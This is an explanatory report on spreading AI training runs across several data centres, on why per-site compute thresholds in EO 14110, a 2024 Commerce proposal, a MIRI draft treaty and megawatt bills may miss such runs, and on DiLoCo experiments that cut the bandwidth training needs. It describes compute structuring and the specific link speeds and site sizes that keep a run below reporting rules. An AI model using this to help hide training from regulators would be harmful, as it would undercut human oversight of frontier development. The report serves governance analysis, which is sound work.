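# Training AI models across several data centres, and what it does to compute thresholds set per site

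## Site thresholds and the ways to spread a training run

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a law or proposed law places duties on whoever develops an AI model or owns the hardware. Some thresholds apply to the training run, the long computation that turns data into a working model. Others apply to the site, and require the owner to register or report any facility above a certain capacity. Site thresholds suit large training runs that happen in one data centre. However, developers now train single models across several data centres, sometimes far apart, and researchers have found ways to do this with much less data passing between sites. How much a site threshold can still achieve depends on how developers spread a run and how the rule counts sites.

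Both kinds of threshold are based on floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP used to train the model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast hardware works. Multiplying a speed in FLOP/s by the seconds of work gives the total FLOP. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses the units this way, but some texts, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), write the speed as FLOPS, which is easy to misread as the plural of FLOP. People often give a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, based on an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

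A run threshold is a total in FLOP above which duties apply to a model or its developer, wherever the computing took place. A site threshold is a capacity, usually in FLOP/s or chips, above which a facility must appear on a register or in a report. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) set a run threshold of 10^26 operations and a site threshold of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, or about 100,000 H100s. The order no longer applies, and AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct under the title *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

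The site and run thresholds never matched very closely. At peak speed, a cluster exactly at the site threshold would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. Real runs use their chips less efficiently and last longer. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, assumes 30% of peak speed and a run of 100 days. Under those assumptions, about 39,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations. A developer could therefore train a model over the run threshold on a single cluster well under the site threshold, without splitting the run.

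Other proposals set the hardware threshold far lower. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Among those that name a hardware level at which licensing or monitoring would begin, the levels range from 16 H100s to 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. Keeping every site under 16 chips is a very different engineering problem from keeping every site under 100,000.

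### Why regulators looked to sites

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating hardware on the fact that chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone who has them can copy.

A large cluster is hard to hide. By one estimate, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields, and the owner needs permits and a grid connection. Only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023, according to another estimate. A cluster is also easy to measure, since an inspector who knows the number and model of the chips can work out the FLOP/s. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres able to train large models, and each can cut off a customer.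 A regulator could therefore hope to cover a good part of frontier AI development with a fairly short list of sites.

The same paper acknowledges that most large data centres hold general-purpose servers, and that satellite images don't reliably show which ones hold AI chips. Knowing that a cluster exists also doesn't show what it is computing. These gaps are a reason to have owners report this information.

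Site thresholds rely on the premise that a large training run needs its chips in one place. Sastry and colleagues attribute this concentration to the overhead of communication between chips, and they warned in 2024 that better methods for training across data centres could make large runs harder to find. Epoch AI describes the premise as conventional wisdom and rejects it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of monitoring and enforcement mechanisms, calls it "increasingly fragile". Whether it holds depends largely on how much data a training run has to move, how often, and over what kind of link.

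### Data parallelism, bandwidth and latency

A neural network is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. In each training step, the network makes predictions on a batch of data, and the training program computes how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. These results, one number per parameter, form the gradient. The program uses the gradient to adjust the parameters, then starts on the next batch.

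Data parallelism spreads each step over many machines. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on the network traffic that training produces, describe the sequence:

1. Each machine, or group of machines, holds a replica, meaning a full copy of the model.
2. Each replica receives a different share of the batch and computes its own gradient from it.
3. The replicas exchange and combine their gradients, so that all of them end up with the same result. Engineers call the operation AllReduce; the general name for such an exchange is synchronisation.
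4. Each replica makes the same adjustment to its parameters. The copies are identical again, and the next step can begin.

The third step, in which the chips exchange data, is the hardest to do over a distance. In the tutorial's example, eight chips train a small model of about 128 million parameters. Each chip processes 65,536 tokens (fragments of words) and then takes part in an exchange of 256 megabytes, or two bytes per parameter. The volume grows with the size of the model. *The Big Send-off* (2025), a paper on making these exchanges faster, gives a figure of 4 gigabytes per step for a model of one billion parameters, at four bytes per parameter. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would require an exchange of about 1.3 terabytes per step at two bytes per parameter.

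How long that takes depends on two properties of the link. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link can carry per second. Latency is the delay before data begins to arrive, however small the message. Roughly, then:

time to synchronise = latency + (size of the exchange ÷ bandwidth)

Adding fibre and switches increases bandwidth, but latency has a minimum because light takes time to travel through glass. Epoch AI uses a figure of 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km, which is little compared with a training step that lasts seconds. Bandwidth is the more serious obstacle. Epoch AI calculates that a business internet connection with a bandwidth of 10 gigabits per second and a latency of 100 milliseconds could transmit the gradient of a model with at most 560 million parameters in one second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a single exchange over the same connection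 would take about 18 minutes, of which latency would account for a tenth of a second. Distance itself therefore slows a data-parallel run fairly little. Long links usually have low bandwidth, but a company with enough money can build higher-capacity ones.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a paper on what these techniques mean for AI governance, show what waiting does to a run. Suppose a replica computes for 4 seconds per step. If synchronisation takes 1 second, the run loses 20% of its time. If it takes 60 seconds, as it might over the public internet, the chips compute for only 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time. A developer can improve on this by widening the link, by compressing what the replicas send, or by letting each replica take several steps alone before it synchronises. With H for the number of those inner steps:

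share of time spent computing = (H × time per step) ÷ (H × time per step + time to synchronise)

Set H to 500 in the example and the share rises from 6.25% to just over 97%, with one exchange about every 33 minutes.

The formula gives only how busy the chips are, not how much the model learns from each step. Kryś and colleagues point out that simply synchronising less often lets the replicas drift apart, which seriously damages training. Low-communication methods, of which DiLoCo is the best known, are designed to prevent that damage. The formula also underestimates how busy the chips can be, because it assumes they sit idle during every exchange. *The Big Send-off* describes software that splits the gradient into pieces of 48 to 80 megabytes and sends the first ones while the chips are still working on the rest.

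Developers can also split the model itself, but if they place successive layers at different sites, each site has to wait for its neighbour's output to cross the link, which delays the calculation. Dividing the matrices inside each layer is harder still, because the chips must then exchange data as often as every 1.5 milliseconds in Avesani and colleagues' example. Light travels about 300 km through fibre in that time.

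Epoch AI's design for a run across many sites gives each site its own share of the data and splits the model's layers and matrices only within a data centre. If every site needs at least one whole replica of the model, a useful site has a minimum size, which rises with the size of the model. Kryś and colleagues list it as an open question whether methods like DiLoCo, which reduce communication between replicas, could also reduce it when layers and matrices are split across sites. An answer would matter most to people who want to train on very small installations.

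### Three arrangements

*Linked large sites* are a few very large data centres that are connected by dedicated fibre and synchronise at every training step. The run proceeds much as it would in one building, except that some connections are slow. The usual reason for linking sites is that enough electricity is hard to supply at one location. Kryś and colleagues put the largest runs of 2025 well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Both runs probably belong in this category, although the distances between the sites are not public. Microsoft has been planning a network of linked sites for the same purpose.

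*Loosely connected data centres* are a handful of facilities that synchronise rarely, over ordinary links. This arrangement depends on low-communication training. It needs no new fibre, so there is no construction work to notice, and the facilities may belong to different cloud companies. That makes it the natural setting for compute structuring, the literature's term for splitting computing work into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold. The name comes from banking, where people divide a large deposit into small ones to avoid a report under money-laundering rules.

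*Many small sites* are tens to thousands of installations that train one model over the public internet. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters, on chips on different continents that synchronised every 38 minutes. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) aims for training tasks small enough for consumer machines, so that networks of small actors could build capable models together. Nobody knows how much computing power such a network could gather. One precedent is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. It drew on about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and was the first pool of computers to pass 10^18 FLOP/s. That is a hundredth of the executive order's threshold for one data centre, but Kryś and colleagues caution that the figure doesn't apply to AI training, which puts very different demands on the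 hardware.

The boundaries are blurred. A company with dedicated fibre may still choose to synchronise rarely, and rules differ on which sites count as small.

The literature uses the words "distributed" and "decentralised" inconsistently. Engineers have long called any training run on more than one chip distributed, which now covers every large model. Sastry and colleagues call training decentralised when a run spans several data centres, whoever owns them. Epoch AI also calls its design decentralised, though a single company would run all 23 sites. Kryś and colleagues propose using "distributed" for training across physically distant pools of hardware under a central coordinator, as with GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" for training on hardware that a community contributes, without a central coordinating body, as with INTELLECT-1.

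The distinction between distributed and decentralised training is useful for deciding whom a regulator could hold responsible. It is less useful for site thresholds because it does not specify how large the sites are or how they connect. A company that quietly rented space in a hundred small facilities would be doing distributed training in this sense, but its buildings would look like those of a community project. The decentralised category is also partly a prediction, because Kryś and colleagues say that no training protocol was fully decentralised when they wrote.

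### Missing a site, or missing the system

A site threshold can fail in two ways when a developer spreads a training run across several sites. The regulator may never learn of a site, or it may have every site on the register and not realise that they work as one system.

Under the executive order's figure of 100,000 H100s per site, a developer with ten sites of 90,000 chips each has nothing to report, so 900,000 chips stay off the register. A developer with the same total at three sites of 300,000 reports them all, but as three entries, which need not show that one training run uses all three sites. Sastry and colleagues value hardware figures partly because someone who knows a cluster's specifications can judge whether it could train a model of a given size, and can check a developer's statements about run thresholds against that. A regulator who judges each of the three entries separately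 will underestimate the compute available for the run by a factor of three.

How serious it is to miss a site depends on how high the threshold is. At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues use, 90,000 H100s need about 115 megawatts before cooling, so a site of that size would be a conspicuous building with a very large electricity contract even if it did not have to register. Fifteen H100s, just under the lowest proposed threshold, need about 19 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary room. A threshold that low would bring nearly every serious AI facility onto the register and leave out only sites that are hard to find.

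Lowering the threshold does not help with the developer that has three registered sites, however. In that case the regulator does not know how the sites are connected. It would need either evidence of the connection or an aggregation rule, a legal test for when to add the capacity of separate sites together and compare the total with one threshold. Linked large sites mostly raise this second problem, since each is likely to exceed any threshold by itself. Many small sites mostly raise the first problem, sites that fall below the threshold. Loosely connected data centres can raise either, depending on their size.

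## How laws and proposals define a computing site

As far as the public record shows, no law in force in December 2026 requires anyone to register a site because of how much AI training it could do. The United States adopted such a requirement in 2023 and dropped it in January 2025. Between those dates, the Commerce Department proposed a version with different wording, and researchers have since drafted a far stricter one for a possible treaty. The wording of these texts is good evidence of which training runs split across sites a rule would cover if everyone obeyed it, but not of whether a regulator would catch someone who didn't.

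### Executive Order 14110: a single data centre

Under Executive Order 14110, the Secretary of Commerce had to require a report from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The order also supplied a definition to use until the Secretary wrote another. As printed in the Federal Register, it had these conditions:

- The machines are "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
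- Data-centre networking of over 100 Gbit/s connects them "transitively". A fast link from machine A to machine B and another from B to C therefore puts A and C in the same cluster, even if no cable runs directly between them.
- Together they have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A cluster had to meet every condition, so two buildings in different cities could not count as one cluster, even if fibre connected them. It was unclear whether a campus of several buildings counted as a single datacenter. Each report had to include the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. It did not have to include links to other clusters, although Commerce could presumably have asked about them.

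The order's threshold for training runs partly made up for this. Companies developing models with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) had to report their training activities wherever the hardware was. An American developer that obeyed the order would have disclosed a run split across sites, but the government would still have lacked a separate list of hardware to compare with the developer's account.

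The single-datacenter test had a more serious effect on a provision that required Commerce to propose regulations making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models on their machines. Until Commerce set other criteria, a model counted if it both required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the conditions above. Suppose a foreign developer had rented 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres and used them together for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Neither data centre would have contained a qualifying cluster, so the cloud company would not have had to report the run, even though it used twice the threshold number of operations.

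Commerce had little time to apply these provisions. According to a note in the U.S. Code, Executive Order 14148 revoked President Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after he signed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, but the Code is the better authority.

### The 2024 proposal: link speed without location

In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed regulations to implement the reporting duties. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) covered clusters whose machines are connected, again transitively, by "data center networking" faster than 300 Gbit/s and have a combined theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. It tripled the earlier link speed and dropped the wording about a single datacenter.

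The two definitions are easy to confuse. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) describes the proposed threshold as higher than the order's, which is true of the link speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises the original order by its capacity and link speed but omits the co-location condition, which makes the order look more like the proposal than it was. In its own commentary, the bureau first says that it has included the order's technical conditions, and then asks for comments on an updated set.

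Dropping the co-location condition matters more than the change in speed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 400 Gbit/s or more as the standard for connections in modern data centres, so raising the threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s would probably exclude few large AI clusters. Without the co-location condition, however, several sites linked by fast fibre could count as one cluster. A company with ten sites of 90,000 H100s each would then have to report 900,000 chips instead of none, and a company with three sites of 300,000 each would file one entry for the total instead of one per site.

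Whether the proposal covers linked sites depends on what "data center networking" means, which the proposal doesn't define. The term could mean any network that connects data centres, or only the network inside one. The bureau's discussion of its thresholds doesn't explain why the co-location condition was dropped, so it is hard to know whether the drafters meant to cover linked sites.

If the broader reading is right, 300 Gbit/s is a fairly good dividing line between linked large sites and loosely connected data centres. At that speed, the 1.3-terabyte exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 36 seconds. A developer who wants to synchronise after every step, with steps that last a few seconds, needs a much faster link, so its linked sites would count as one reportable cluster. Data centres that use low-communication training need far less bandwidth and would still count separately.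 Because the threshold is a specific number, a developer also knows exactly which speed to stay below to keep its sites from being counted together.

The duty would fall on a US person or company that acquires, develops or comes into possession of a cluster. If a developer rents half of the machines from one cloud company and half from another, neither company possesses the whole cluster, and it is debatable whether the developer does.

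The definition of capacity is also open to argument. The proposal excludes sparsity, which lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero and so raises its advertised speed. But neither the order nor the proposal specifies the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so a capacity of 10^20 operations per second could mean about 100,000 H100s if measured at 16 bits, or 50,000 at 8 bits.

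Owners would have had to notify the bureau every quarter and include their plans for the next six months, so the government would often have known about a cluster before anyone switched it on. When it published the proposal, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) does not appear to have become law. A tracking site lists it as a proposed rule whose comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and it is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew it. The proposal rests partly on the revoked executive order and partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The bureau had already used that power in January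 2024 to send AI developers a mandatory survey. A future administration might therefore be able to revive similar requirements without a new statute.

### The covered chip cluster: machines that work together

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a much stricter regime. Their draft treaty, which no state has adopted, would stop progress towards AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require its approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. To enforce these limits, it would monitor every "covered chip cluster".

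A covered chip cluster has more than 16 H100-equivalents that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The chips are physically co-located.
- The bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- The chips are "networked to perform workloads together".

The executive order required a cluster to be in one place. Under this definition, being in one place is enough by itself for chips to count as a cluster, so three servers with eight H100s each in the same building form a covered cluster even if nobody has connected them.

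Scher and colleagues chose the numbers so that ordinary people would not break the rules by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and 25 Gbit/s is faster than internet connections outside data centres. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the proposal's limit on runs, 10^24 operations, and at a more realistic 30% of that speed, almost seven. One unmonitored site is therefore close to useless for a prohibited run. Ten working together could finish in about eight months, ignoring the time they lose to communication, so the proposal depends heavily on counting sites together.

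The condition about performing workloads together most directly aggregates chips by function. Suppose two offices in different cities have ten H100s each and a 1 Gbit/s link between them. While each office trains its own model, neither has a covered cluster. Once they start training one model together, they have a cluster of 20 H100-equivalents, which is over the limit, even though the hardware and the link haven't changed. The condition would still apply if the offices were farther apart or the link were slower.

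An inspector can count chips and look up the speed of a link, but needs to know what the chips are computing to apply the functional test. Monitoring would provide that knowledge, but it is supposed to begin once someone has recognised a covered cluster. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that someone caught with one small site could deny that it was part of anything larger, even though the definition already covered distributed training. MIRI has since added a memory limit to the definition.

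The functional test is also broad because it applies to "workloads", which need not involve training. Volunteers who lend their graphics chips to a shared protein simulation could become part of a covered cluster, depending on how the treaty's annex defines AI chips. That would conflict with the aim of leaving ordinary people alone.

It also isn't entirely clear how far the bandwidth test reaches. Adding up the connections of three hundred small sites with 100 Mbit/s each gives 30 Gbit/s, which would make the sites a covered cluster regardless of what they are doing. But Scher and colleagues justify the threshold by comparing it with a single internet connection, so they may not have intended this result.

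### Data centres measured in megawatts

Since 2025, American lawmakers have paid much attention to data centres, mostly because of their electricity and water use. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed AB 1577, which directs the state's Energy Commission to set up a registry process for data-centre operators. KALW's *Governor Newsom signs bundle of data center regulations* (2026) describes it as one of seven laws meant to inform communities about the effects of data centres on electricity, water and land, and mentions no threshold for computing power. If the registry lists each operator's buildings, it could at least help a regulator see which sites have the same owner.

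H.R. 9183, a pending federal bill, comes closer to a site threshold for AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), it would require yearly environmental reports from any "facility or connected group" above 50 megawatts that houses infrastructure for training or running AI. "Connected group" amounts to an aggregation rule, but buildings can be connected by a shared site, a shared electricity supply or a data network, and only the data network is very relevant to training. Representative Don Beyer introduced the bill in June 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

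Two other US measures, neither of them a scheme for overseeing training, set thresholds in megawatts. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an executive order of July 2025, speeds up permits for facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026) describes a bill, passed by the Senate but not yet by the House, that would make data centres above 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of expanding the grid.

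An environmental register with a 50-megawatt threshold might list more of the relevant sites than the 2023 order would have. A 50-megawatt site holds at most about 40,000 H100s, which is less than half the order's threshold but roughly enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. However, the register would not distinguish training from answering users' queries. Newer chips also do more computing per megawatt, so a site just below 50 megawatts could train a larger model each year.

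### Run thresholds in force

Laws that regulate AI training by its size set their thresholds for the training run rather than the site. As Rahman summarises them, the EU AI Act requires safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish certain information and report incidents. SB 53 also prohibits these developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for violations.

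Neither number is set per site. A training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the European threshold whether it takes place in one data centre or fifty. A model above that threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act allows the threshold to be updated.

A developer therefore gains nothing under these laws by splitting a run, as long as it reports the total honestly. But splitting makes the total harder for anyone else to check. A cloud company's billing records cover only its own machines, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves. None of them has an independent technical way to confirm those figures or to tell whether anyone has split a run across reporting boundaries.

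A site register could provide part of that check, but only if its threshold were low. At 30% of peak speed, about 3,900 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in 100 days and draw less than 5 megawatts, excluding cooling. The executive order, the 2024 proposal and all of the megawatt thresholds above would not cover a site of that size, even if it did the whole training run alone.

### Which arrangements the wording covers

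In the table, "yes" means the wording covers an arrangement whose total is large enough, assuming the regulator knows the facts. "Separately" means the rule applies the threshold to each site on its own.

| Text | Unit and number | Boundary test | Status in December 2026 | Linked large sites | Loosely connected data centres | Many small sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, site threshold | 10^20 operations per second | One data centre *and* links over 100 Gbit/s | Revoked January 2025 | Separately | Separately, if large enough | No |
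| Executive Order 14110, reports on foreign cloud customers | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster of 10^20 per second | Same as above | Revoked January 2025 | Unclear if no single site does the whole run | No, if each site is below 10^20 | No |
| Commerce proposal of 2024, site threshold | More than 10^20 operations per second | Links over 300 Gbit/s; no location test | Proposed; apparently never final | As one cluster, if fibre between sites counts | Separately, if large enough | No |
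| Covered chip cluster of Scher and colleagues, original version | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Same place, *or* over 25 Gbit/s in total, *or* shared workloads | Researchers' draft | Yes, as one cluster | Yes, as one cluster | Yes, as one cluster |
| H.R. 9183 | More than 50 megawatts | Facility or "connected group" | Pending bill | Separately, or together if "connected" includes data links | Separately, if large enough | Unlikely |
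| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP per model | None | In force | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP per model | None | In force | Yes | Yes | Yes |

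## Experiments with training that synchronises rarely

A rule that uses link speed to decide which sites belong together works only if a shared training run needs a fast link. Since 2023, researchers at Google have published several methods for training one model over slow links, and their papers contain much of the controlled evidence on the subject. In a typical experiment, they train the same model twice, once with synchronisation at every step and once with replicas that train separately for long stretches, and compare how well the two versions predict new text. This isolates the effect of rare synchronisation on a model's quality, but the models are far smaller than those at the frontier.

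### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is the method on which the others build. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a run with two nested loops: an inner loop in which each replica trains alone, and an outer loop in which the replicas combine their progress. One round goes as follows:

1. All replicas start with the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each replica trains on its own share of the data for H inner steps. It uses AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters.
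3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference gives the distance and direction it has moved in H steps.
4. The replicas exchange these differences and average them. With M replicas, where θ_m stands for the new parameters of replica m, the average is Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m).
5. A second optimiser, the outer one, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ_old.
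6. Every replica adopts the updated parameters and begins the next round.

The outer optimiser is Nesterov momentum, which also takes earlier rounds into account. In its usual form:

v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

Here v is a running sum of the averages from earlier rounds, μ sets how quickly their influence fades, and η is the size of the outer step. Suppose one parameter starts the first round at 1.00, and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so their average, Δ, is 0.08. With μ = 0.9 and η = 0.8, the new value is about 0.88. The outer step moves the parameter in the same direction as the replicas did, but further than either.

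With μ = 0 and η = 1, the new value would be 0.92, the plain average of the two replicas. That is federated averaging, an older method developed for training on data held on many separate devices. Douillard and colleagues found that a version without momentum performed poorly, and they chose Nesterov momentum because it gave the best results. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, point out that Δ is generally not the gradient of any function. The theory is still incomplete, so the case for DiLoCo rests on experiments.

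### The first test

Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million parameters in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. They then continued with eight replicas for 128 rounds of 500 inner steps each, and compared the result with other ways of using the same compute. They measured quality by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones.

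| Method for the last 64,000 steps | Compute | Time | Synchronisation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | None | 16.23 |
| Ordinary data parallelism, batch 8 times larger | 8× | 1× | Every step | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas | 8× | 1× | Every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | None | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than ordinary data parallelism with the same compute in the same time, while synchronising 500 times less often. This doesn't show that rare synchronisation improves training in general, because Douillard and colleagues tuned the outer optimiser but not the inner settings, and the ordinary run had to use a batch eight times larger than usual. Charles and colleagues later found that very large batches hurt ordinary training much more than DiLoCo. When they tuned both methods separately, DiLoCo with eight replicas did slightly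 worse than ordinary training at every model size they tested.

In the first paper, raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication by a factor of 20 and increased perplexity by only 2.9%. Starting DiLoCo from random parameters, without the 24,000 ordinary steps, changed perplexity by about 0.1. It also made little difference whether the replicas trained on similar data or each on a different cluster of texts, so sites in a shared run need not hold the same mix of data.

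Adding replicas helped much less. Going from 8 to 64 replicas, each doing the same number of steps, multiplied the compute by eight but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. For a developer who wants to divide a run among many sites, this small gain is a more serious limitation than the slow link.

### Total traffic and peak traffic

DiLoCo sends less data in total, but each synchronisation sends every parameter across the link at once. If a model of 100 billion parameters trains at two sites, one exchange at 16 bits per parameter is 1.6 trillion bits. With 10 seconds per step, synchronising at every step requires an average of 160 Gbit/s in each direction. Synchronising every 100 steps (H = 100) means one exchange per 1,000 seconds of computing, which lowers the average to 1.6 Gbit/s.

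A link of 1.6 Gbit/s would still be too slow for plain DiLoCo. The exchange would take 1,000 seconds, as long as the hundred steps before it, so the chips would be idle half the time. To keep them computing 95% of the time, the exchange would have to finish in about 53 seconds. That requires a link of about 30 Gbit/s, which would be unused for the rest of each round.

Charles and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with 20-second steps. Ordinary training needed 687 Gbit/s between sites to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. For the same utilisation, DiLoCo needed 72 Gbit/s with H = 100 and 28 Gbit/s with H = 300. Synchronising a hundred times less often therefore cut the required link speed only about tenfold.

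Adding sites somewhat raises the bandwidth each site needs. If n sites pass their updates around a ring, each sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the update. This multiplier is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, and it never exceeds 2. In the 100-billion-parameter example, eight sites would each need an average of 2.8 Gbit/s with H = 100.

### Streaming DiLoCo

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, brought peak traffic down with three changes.

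"Streaming DiLoCo" first divides the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronises them at different steps. Each fragment still goes a fixed number of steps, H, between synchronisations. In a model with 24 layers, this cuts the peak amount of data sent at once by a factor of eight.

The second change lets the replicas continue training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined update arrives a few steps later, each replica merges it with its current parameters. In a test with a model of 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. (Loss is the error that training is meant to reduce, and perplexity is an exponential function of it.) The paper recommends a delay of at most five steps, because longer ones save little extra time.

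The third change compresses the updates to 4 bits per parameter. One bit gives the sign and three give the approximate size, so each number is rounded to a power of two. The receiving program adds the updates at 32-bit precision, which keeps rounding errors from building up. Another compression method, sending only some of the numbers and treating the rest as zero, did significantly worse in the same tests.

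In the 100-billion-parameter example, 4-bit updates reduce the average from 1.6 to 0.4 Gbit/s. The required link speed also comes close to the average, because the traffic is no longer sent in one burst. If the model has 108 layers split into 36 equal fragments, each fragment is about 11 billion bits at 4 bits per parameter, and sending it within one 10-second step takes 1.1 Gbit/s. The paper's own simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model gives a similar result, with between 1 and 5 Gbit/s enough to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, compared with 300 Gbit/s for ordinary training.

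In the same simulation, the bandwidth that ordinary training needs rises from 100 to 300 Gbit/s as models grow from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, while Streaming DiLoCo needs only 1 to 5 Gbit/s across that range. A larger model has more data to send, but each training step also takes longer, which leaves more time to send it.

Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 1 billion parameters on between 25 billion and 250 billion tokens. At 25 billion tokens, ordinary training exchanged 441 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.1 terabytes, 400 times less. At 250 billion tokens, both methods ended with a loss of 2.45. On separate tests of knowledge and reasoning, Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly higher on two and about two points lower on a third. They estimate that, over a 1 Gbit/s link, the largest run would take 1,097 hours with ordinary training and under nine hours with Streaming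 DiLoCo.

These experiments used only two replicas, and the paper names increasing that number as the most needed next step. Reproducing the method may also take some expertise. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to overlap training and communication without the fragments, on models of 1.5 billion parameters. Google had not released its code, and the published description was ambiguous in places, so the researchers checked the details with its authors. Training still broke down, after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. The researchers concluded that the fragments are crucial for stable training. Someone who assembles a low-communication run from published parts therefore can't assume that each part will work without the others.

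### What extra replicas cost

Charles and colleagues measured more systematically how adding replicas affects the loss. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight replicas and H = 30, and tuned the settings for each combination. They used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. Every version of a model trained on the same amount of data. The table gives the loss for five of the sizes.

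| Parameters | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

Training with two replicas did better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters and above. With eight replicas, it did 3.9% worse than ordinary training at the smallest size and 1.1% worse at 2.4 billion parameters. A single replica with an outer optimiser, which does not reduce communication, did better than ordinary training at every size.

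A 1% difference in loss sounds trivial, but loss falls very slowly as compute rises, so making up the difference can be expensive. Epoch AI puts the cost of eight replicas at about 1.5 times the compute of one. The data allow a check. Charles and colleagues fitted this formula to their DiLoCo results, with N for the number of parameters and M for the number of replicas:

loss = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

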